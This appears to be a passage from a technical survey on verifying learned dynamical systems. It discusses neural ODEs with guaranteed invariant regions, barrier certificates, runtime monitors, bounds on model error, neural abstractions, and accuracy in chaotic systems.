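In 2026, two groups published neural ODEs that have an invariant region whatever their weights. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (Liu, Wang and Manchester, 2026) presents one that guides a robot from any safe starting point to any safe goal. An invertible network g maps the safe region onto a ball of radius 1. As the robot's state x changes, the point z = g(x) moves straight towards the goal's image z*, following z' = λ·(z* − z) with λ positive. A ball contains the straight line between any two of its points, so z stays in the ball and x stays in the safe region.

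The barrier function is h = 1 − |z|². At the edge of the ball it changes at the rate 2λ·(1 − z·z*), which is never negative. The model also has a Lyapunov function, the squared distance from z to z*, which shows that the robot reaches the goal. This function can't serve as the barrier because it varies along the edge. Having both guarantees in one model is useful because a system can have a Lyapunov function and a barrier function that no single controller satisfies together.

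The network learns the safe region from examples of safe and unsafe points, so the proof covers the learned region, which is the set of points that g maps into the ball. That region could include a wall that lies between the examples. A region with a hole can't be mapped onto a ball in this way, so the method can't handle a room with an obstacle in the middle. Liu and colleagues tested the model on a two-dimensional corridor, for a robot that follows velocity commands exactly.

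Betteti and colleagues extend the Hamiltonian models described earlier with friction and an external input u. Their *port-Hamiltonian* neural ODE is

z' = (J − R)·∇H + G·u,

where H is a learned energy, J moves the state without changing the energy, R acts as friction and G determines how the input enters. With no input the energy can't rise, so a region around a low point of H with energy below some level is invariant. With an input, the region stays invariant if friction removes energy at least as fast as the input can add it everywhere on the boundary. The spiral has this form, with H = |x|²/2 and friction of 0.1, and the largest permitted input on a circle of radius r is 0.1r, as before.

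The form of the model guarantees that a safe region exists, but not that trajectories stay inside it under inputs of a useful size. For example, ordinary friction on a spring acts only on its velocity v. It removes energy in proportion to v², while an external force can add energy in proportion to v. Near the turning points, where v is small, even a tiny force can increase the energy, so the certified input is zero. To certify a larger input, the learned friction must remove energy at least as fast as the input can add it everywhere on the region's boundary. Betteti and colleagues tested their method on several systems, including a small drone with 12 state variables, and report that its regions tolerate larger inputs than those from comparable methods. The certificates apply to the learned model's internal state.

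### Learning a certificate for a known equation

Other researchers keep the equation fixed and train a second network as its barrier function. Tools such as FOSSIL alternate between training this network and asking a solver for counterexamples. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine the two steps. Their barrier function B has the opposite sign from h and must satisfy three conditions:

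- B is positive at all unsafe states.
- B is zero or negative at all starting states.
- B is falling along trajectories wherever it equals zero.

The program computes the training loss from zonotopes that enclose all the values B or its rate of change can have over a set of states. For example, the first part of the loss is zero only if the lowest value in the enclosure for the unsafe states is positive. For the third condition, the program repeatedly splits the state space and discards pieces where B can't be zero. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere, so the certificate is valid by construction.

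The table gives average times in seconds for four of the 13 test systems. SynNBC also alternates between training and checking, and PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates. Neither can handle nonpolynomial equations.

| System | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
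| Nonpolynomial | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in all ten runs on every system, while FOSSIL failed in two of ten on the eight-dimensional system. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. The perfect success rate of set-based training depends on choosing the right network for each system. A one-layer network always solved one four-dimensional linear system, but a deeper network succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs. The certificate networks are tiny, with at most ten neurons per hidden layer. The time for each training pass is proportional to the number of pieces that cover the zero set, but nothing limits how many pieces a harder problem needs.

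Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested their method on 13 systems, all with handwritten equations. The method needs only an enclosure of the vector field, which zonotopes can also provide for a neural ODE, but they didn't test this. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers learned dynamics, but in the form of ReLU networks that map one state directly to the next. When a candidate certificate fails for a region, its method searches for a smaller invariant region inside it. In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) learn certificates from sampled trajectories and guarantee them only with a stated probability.

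### Checking a certificate during use

A certificate that is too large to verify in advance may still be useful if it is checked during operation. Henzinger and colleagues use a monitor that, at each observation, encloses all the states the system can reach within a short, chosen time and checks the barrier conditions only there. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over. Checking only these states avoids most of the exponential computation, because one trajectory passes through only a tiny part of a six-dimensional space.

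The monitor also covers the times between observations. Each check must finish before the next observation, and it covers a period two observation intervals longer than the warning time the user wants. The next check therefore extends the guarantee before the current one expires.

On the satellite model, which uses known, linearised equations, a check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, including with the certificate on which SEEV ran out of time. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds. With that certificate, the monitor found violations of the barrier conditions in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead. Many of these warnings may be unnecessary, because the enclosure includes states that the satellite would never reach.

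The monitor doesn't show before deployment that a system is safe, and it relies on a backup controller that can always bring the system back. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the satellite is already close to the edge of the certified region, the backup may not have time to act. Checks also take longest there, because the monitor must examine more of the certificate's linear pieces.

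## What a proof about the model says about the real system

The guarantees so far concern a learned equation or the output of its solver. A proof about the learned equation also covers the real system if their vector fields differ by no more than a known amount wherever the trajectories go. A program can compute that amount when the real equations are available, but finding it from measurements alone requires an assumption about how the system behaves between measurements.

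### How an error in the field becomes an error in the state

Let the real system follow x' = f(x) and the model y' = N(y), where N is the trained network, and start both from the same state. The difference between their velocities has two parts:

f(x) − N(y) = [f(x) − N(x)] + [N(x) − N(y)].

The first part is the model's error at the real state. Suppose its length is at most e. The second part compares the model's velocities at two different states, so it makes the distance d between x and y grow at a rate of at most m·d, where m bounds the logarithmic norm of the model's Jacobian. Together, d' ≤ m·d + e. Since d starts at zero,

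d(T) ≤ e·(exp(mT) − 1)/m.

If m is zero, the bound is e·T.

The spiral's logarithmic norm is −0.1, so with e = 0.01 the real and predicted states never differ by more than 0.1, however long the run. Replacing the logarithmic norm with the Lipschitz constant, 2.0025, raises the bound after 10 time units to about 2.5 million.

The first of these bounds can't be improved. Suppose the model is the spiral, and the real system has an extra push of 0.01 away from the origin. The real state's distance r from the origin then follows r' = −0.1r + 0.01, so the real state approaches the circle of radius 0.1 while the model's state approaches the origin.

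In the safety example, the model's x₂ peaks at 0.878, at about t = 2.3, and the limit is 0.9. An error of 0.01 can move the state by at most 0.021 by then, so the real system also stays below the limit. With an error of 0.012, this argument would no longer show that the real system is safe.

The bound on e has to hold at the states the real system visits, which nobody knows in advance. It's enough for the bound to hold throughout a region that contains the model's reachable tube, widened on every side by d(T). The real trajectory can't leave this region without first leaving the widened tube, and the bound keeps it in the tube as long as it is in the region.

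A proof of invariance requires the model to be accurate only on the boundary of the set. The unit disc remains invariant under the spiral with disturbances of up to 0.1, so it is also invariant for the real system if the two vector fields differ by at most 0.1 on the unit circle, even if the model is badly wrong inside the disc.

### Why a low test error is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average error on test data, but the bound needs the largest error over a whole region. If a field is off by 1 on one ten-thousandth of the region and exact everywhere else, its mean squared error is only 0.0001.

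Test data also tend to come from the same trajectories as the training data, or from similar ones. The three fields that agreed on the unit circle would all have zero error on test data from the circle, although they behave differently in the region around it. Many tests compare predicted states rather than velocities, and over a step of 0.01, a velocity error of 1 changes the next state by only 0.01.

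*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a discrete-time model. The network predicted the next 50 states of a simple quadratic system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. A verifier then searched the whole domain for errors above 0.1. It certified 99.03% of the domain but found 29 counterexamples.

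### One controller and three models of a car

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the cruise-control benchmark, in which one car follows another, to verify a known system alongside learned versions of it. Their range of starting speeds was narrower than in TNODEV's runs. They kept the same controller and tried three models of the two cars: the benchmark's original equations and two neural ODEs trained on simulation data. In both neural ODEs, fixed equations link position, speed and acceleration, and the network supplies only the rate at which each acceleration changes. One network is linear and the other uses tanh.

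All three versions were proved safe from the same starting conditions. The proof took 14.9 seconds for the original equations, 0.86 seconds for the linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds for the tanh neural ODE. The original equations gave the smallest reachable set and the linear model the largest.

Each of the three proofs is about a different set of equations. The proofs for the learned models would apply to the original equations only with a bound on the learned models' error, which the paper doesn't give. The agreement between all three suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the verdict doesn't depend on small details of the model.

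None of the three proofs covers a real car. The original equations are themselves a model, and the training data came from simulation, so the study involves no measurements of a vehicle. The learned models also can't represent air resistance that increases with speed, because their networks are designed to receive the accelerations and the commands but not the speeds.

Still, the linear model took only a seventeenth as long as the original equations. If someone could bound its error, it would be a good substitute for them.

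### Replacing a known equation with a network

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, construct substitutes with such a bound for systems whose equations are known. The original equation may be hard to verify, whereas a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which existing tools handle well. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network N to match f at sampled states.
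2. Ask an SMT solver to find a state anywhere in the region where f and N differ by more than e. If it finds one, add that state and others near it to the training data and train again.
3. Once the solver has proved that no such state exists, form the equation x' = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value of size up to e at any moment.
4. Verify this equation, which Abate and colleagues call a *neural abstraction*.

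Every trajectory of the real equation is also a trajectory of the abstraction, because d can equal f(x) − N(x) at each moment. The abstraction is therefore an over-approximation, and if it is safe, so is the original system.

One of the paper's examples is a water tank whose level follows x' = 1.5 − √x. The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and must stay below 2 for two time units. The slope of √x is infinite at 0, which defeats tools that rely on derivatives, but its values are easy to approximate. Even a single straight line, 0.177 + 0.707x, stays within 0.177 of √x between 0 and 2. Every trajectory of the tank therefore also satisfies

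x' = 1.323 − 0.707x + d, with d between −0.177 and 0.177.

The fastest-rising trajectory of this linear equation reaches 1.61 at t = 2, so the tank is safe. The true level reaches only about 1.30.

The networks in the paper have more pieces. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs corresponds to a region with flat sides, where the network is linear. Together the pieces form a *hybrid automaton*, a system that follows one equation in each region and switches to another when it crosses a border. The 26 neurons of the jet-engine network have about 67 million possible patterns, but only eight occur in the region of interest. The program finds these by setting one neuron at a time to active or inactive and dropping any combination whose region is empty. The tool SpaceEx then computes the reachable sets.

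The table compares the total times in seconds with those of Flow\*, applied directly to the original equations.

| Model | State variables | Flow\* | Neural abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 | 215 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 62 | 219 |
| Exponential | 2 | Blew up | 308 |
| Water tank | 1 | No result | 49 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | No result | 19 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | No result | 59 |

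Abate and colleagues describe neural abstractions and Flow\* as comparable on ordinary models, but Flow\* was 165 times as fast on the jet engine and 3.5 times as fast on the steam governor. Neural abstractions are more useful for the other four models, where Flow\* failed. On the first three models, certifying the error took most of the time. For the jet engine, it took 194 seconds, while computing the reachable sets took 1.8 seconds.

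### Precision against computing time

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds of network: piecewise constant, piecewise linear, and sigmoidal, which has no pieces. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for each coordinate, and the time includes computing the reachable sets over one time unit.

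| Model | Kind of network | Error bound | Pieces | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Linear | 0.12 | 24 | 86 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | Sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 368 |
| Water tanks, 4 variables | Constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 232 |
| Water tanks, 4 variables | Linear | 0.80 | 8 | 21 |
| Water tanks, 4 variables | Sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 133 |
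| Neural ODE, 2 variables | Constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 |
| Neural ODE, 2 variables | Linear | 0.20 | 6 | 18 |
| Neural ODE, 2 variables | Sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 127 |

Linear pieces look like the best compromise in most cases. They also worked on a model with six variables, in 426 seconds on average, but with an error bound of 1.30. Sigmoid networks have no infinite slopes, so Flow\* can handle the abstraction even when it can't handle the original equation.

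In the last three rows, the original equation is a neural ODE with three layers of tanh neurons. A ReLU network with five neurons replaced it, and the whole process took 18 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for Flow\* on the original. This speedup is useful for anyone who has to verify a large neural ODE repeatedly. But if the field neither stretches nor shrinks distances, an error of 0.20 can move the state by up to 0.20 in one time unit. Edwards and colleagues computed reachable sets but didn't test any safety requirement, so it's unclear how often such a coarse abstraction would be good enough.

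Certification is the slow step because the SMT solver has to reason about the network and the nonlinear equation together. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the region into boxes and replacing f in each box with a linear function and a bound on the remainder. For example, if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then x² is between x − 0.25 and x − 0.24. The remaining problem involves only the network and some linear functions, so ordinary network verifiers can handle it. If the verifier returns a counterexample caused only by the remainder, the program splits the box and tries again.

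This method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons on ten systems, taking 0.35 to 95 seconds for each. The SMT solver from the earlier work ran out of time after an hour on eight of the ten. The largest system, a spacecraft, has seven variables.

A harder test compared a learned 4.2-million-parameter model of the chaotic Lorenz system with a compressed 67,000-parameter version. Proving that the two never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The proof bounds only the difference between the two networks, so it doesn't bound the error of either one relative to the Lorenz equations.

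### What data alone can certify

These methods require the real system's vector field, or at least guaranteed bounds on its values. A finite set of measurements can't provide such bounds by itself, because the field could take any value at unmeasured states.

One common assumption is smoothness. Suppose the Lipschitz constant of the real field is at most L and that of the network is at most K. If the model's error is at most s at the measured states, and every state in the region is within a distance r of a measured one, then the error everywhere is at most

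e = s + (L + K)·r.

For the spiral, both constants are about 2. If s is 0.001, r must be about 0.0022 for an overall error of 0.01. Covering a square of side 2.4 with a regular grid then requires measuring the velocity at about 570,000 states, and a five-dimensional cube of the same side requires about 2·10¹⁵. Noise of up to w in the measured velocities adds w to the bound.

The value of L has to come from outside the data. Measurements can show that an assumed L is too small, but they can't confirm that it's large enough, because the field could have a narrow spike between two samples.

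Another approach assumes that the equation has a particular form. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes methods that restrict the unknown dynamics to linear systems or to certain classes of nonlinearity. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of functions from a known list, and that the measurements are noise-free. A short trajectory then determines the weights exactly, so e is zero.

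For the spiral, this can take only three measurements. If we measure its state every 0.1 time units, each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of the current x₁ and x₂, so there are four weights in total. The consecutive states (1, 0), (0.970, −0.197) and (0.903, −0.382) give four equations, which are enough to find all four weights, apart from rounding.

The paper's main example has two state variables and a list of six functions, including e^(−x₁) and the squares of sin x₁ and cos x₁. Wooding and colleagues recovered the equation from a trajectory of length seven. They then trained a network with four hidden neurons as a barrier function and checked it on the recovered equation with an SMT solver.

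The condition on the barrier function is looser than the usual one. The function may rise by up to 0.1 in one step, as long as after two steps it's no higher than before them. It's at most 0 at every starting state and above 0.1 at every unsafe state, so trajectories can't reach the unsafe states. The network met this condition after one round of retraining, although it fails the usual one.

This guarantee depends on the list of functions being complete. With about as many samples as functions, fitting the weights leaves almost no data to test whether it is. If the real system also had a friction term that wasn't on the list, the recovered weights could be wrong without any sign of a problem. The proof also covers only the sampled times, not the motion between them.

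Other methods, such as the statistical certificates of Rickard and colleagues, provide probabilistic guarantees rather than certain ones. These guarantees normally cover only new trajectories drawn in the same way as the data.

### Chaotic systems

For a chaotic system, even a very accurate model can't predict individual states for long. In the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection, nearby trajectories separate exponentially at an average rate of about 0.9 per time unit, so a small error grows roughly 8,000-fold in 10 time units. Researchers therefore often judge models of such systems by their long-run statistics, such as the average state or the share of time spent in each region.

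Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found that a small prediction error doesn't guarantee correct statistics either. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory. One model's vector field had an average error of less than 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long trajectories didn't look like the real ones and had a different distribution of states.

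The models trained this way also had the wrong *Lyapunov exponents*, which are the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge in different directions. The true values are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, and a typical model roughly matched the first but not the last.

Adding the error in the Jacobian to the training loss fixed most of this. In the table, lower is better in every column.

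| Network | Training loss | Distance between distributions | Error in exponents | Error in average state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Values only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | Values and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | Values only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | Values and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | Values only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
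| Fourier | Values and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

A model can have accurate values but very inaccurate slopes. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. This affects verification because the growth rate m comes from the Jacobian. A verifier may correctly find that a learned field expands distances quickly even though the real field doesn't, or the reverse.

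Park and colleagues explain the improvement through *shadowing*. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model's values and Jacobians are both close to the real ones, then each model trajectory stays near some real trajectory for a long time. But that real trajectory may be unusual, with averages that differ from those of almost all others, and the theorem has to assume that this doesn't happen. In one of their tests, on a simple one-dimensional map, the assumption fails and the model trained on Jacobians still has the wrong statistics.

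This remedy also needs the true Jacobians, which ordinary measurements don't include. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, raise this objection and estimate from the data how the flow stretches and squeezes. For each measured state, they track where its neighbours go a moment later and train the model to move the group the same way. They leave out the closest neighbours, whose relative motion is lost in the noise. On three chaotic systems with three to six variables, this made the model's Jacobians much more accurate, and its long-run statistics were about as good as those of the best existing methods.

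*Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) fits the model to the statistics directly. It divides the state space into cells and trains the model to spend the right share of time in each, without requiring it to follow the observed trajectory step by step.

Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, argue that a model can have correct Jacobians at the training states and still misrepresent how the Jacobian changes between them. (This is a different Kang from the one who trained classifiers with stable resting points.) They compare the model's Jacobians with the true system's at randomly shifted states, which also penalises errors in the field's curvature. In 5,000 test runs on the Lorenz system, none of their models' Lyapunov exponents was catastrophically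 wrong. Models trained to match the second derivatives explicitly had such failures with four of the five random seeds.

In another test, on a system with 396 variables, the network had to learn one term of the equations. When the external forcing was increased, models trained only on values and Jacobians moved into large oscillations that the real system doesn't have. The proposed method avoided this, but it needs a simulator that can supply the Jacobian at any state, so it is suited to making fast copies of known models rather than learning from measurements.

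The evidence in all of these studies comes from simulations. A verifier could rule out runaway oscillations in a learned chaotic model by proving that a bounded region is invariant. The result would also hold for the real system if the error in the learned vector field were small enough on the region's boundary. The proof would not show that the model's averages inside the region are right.
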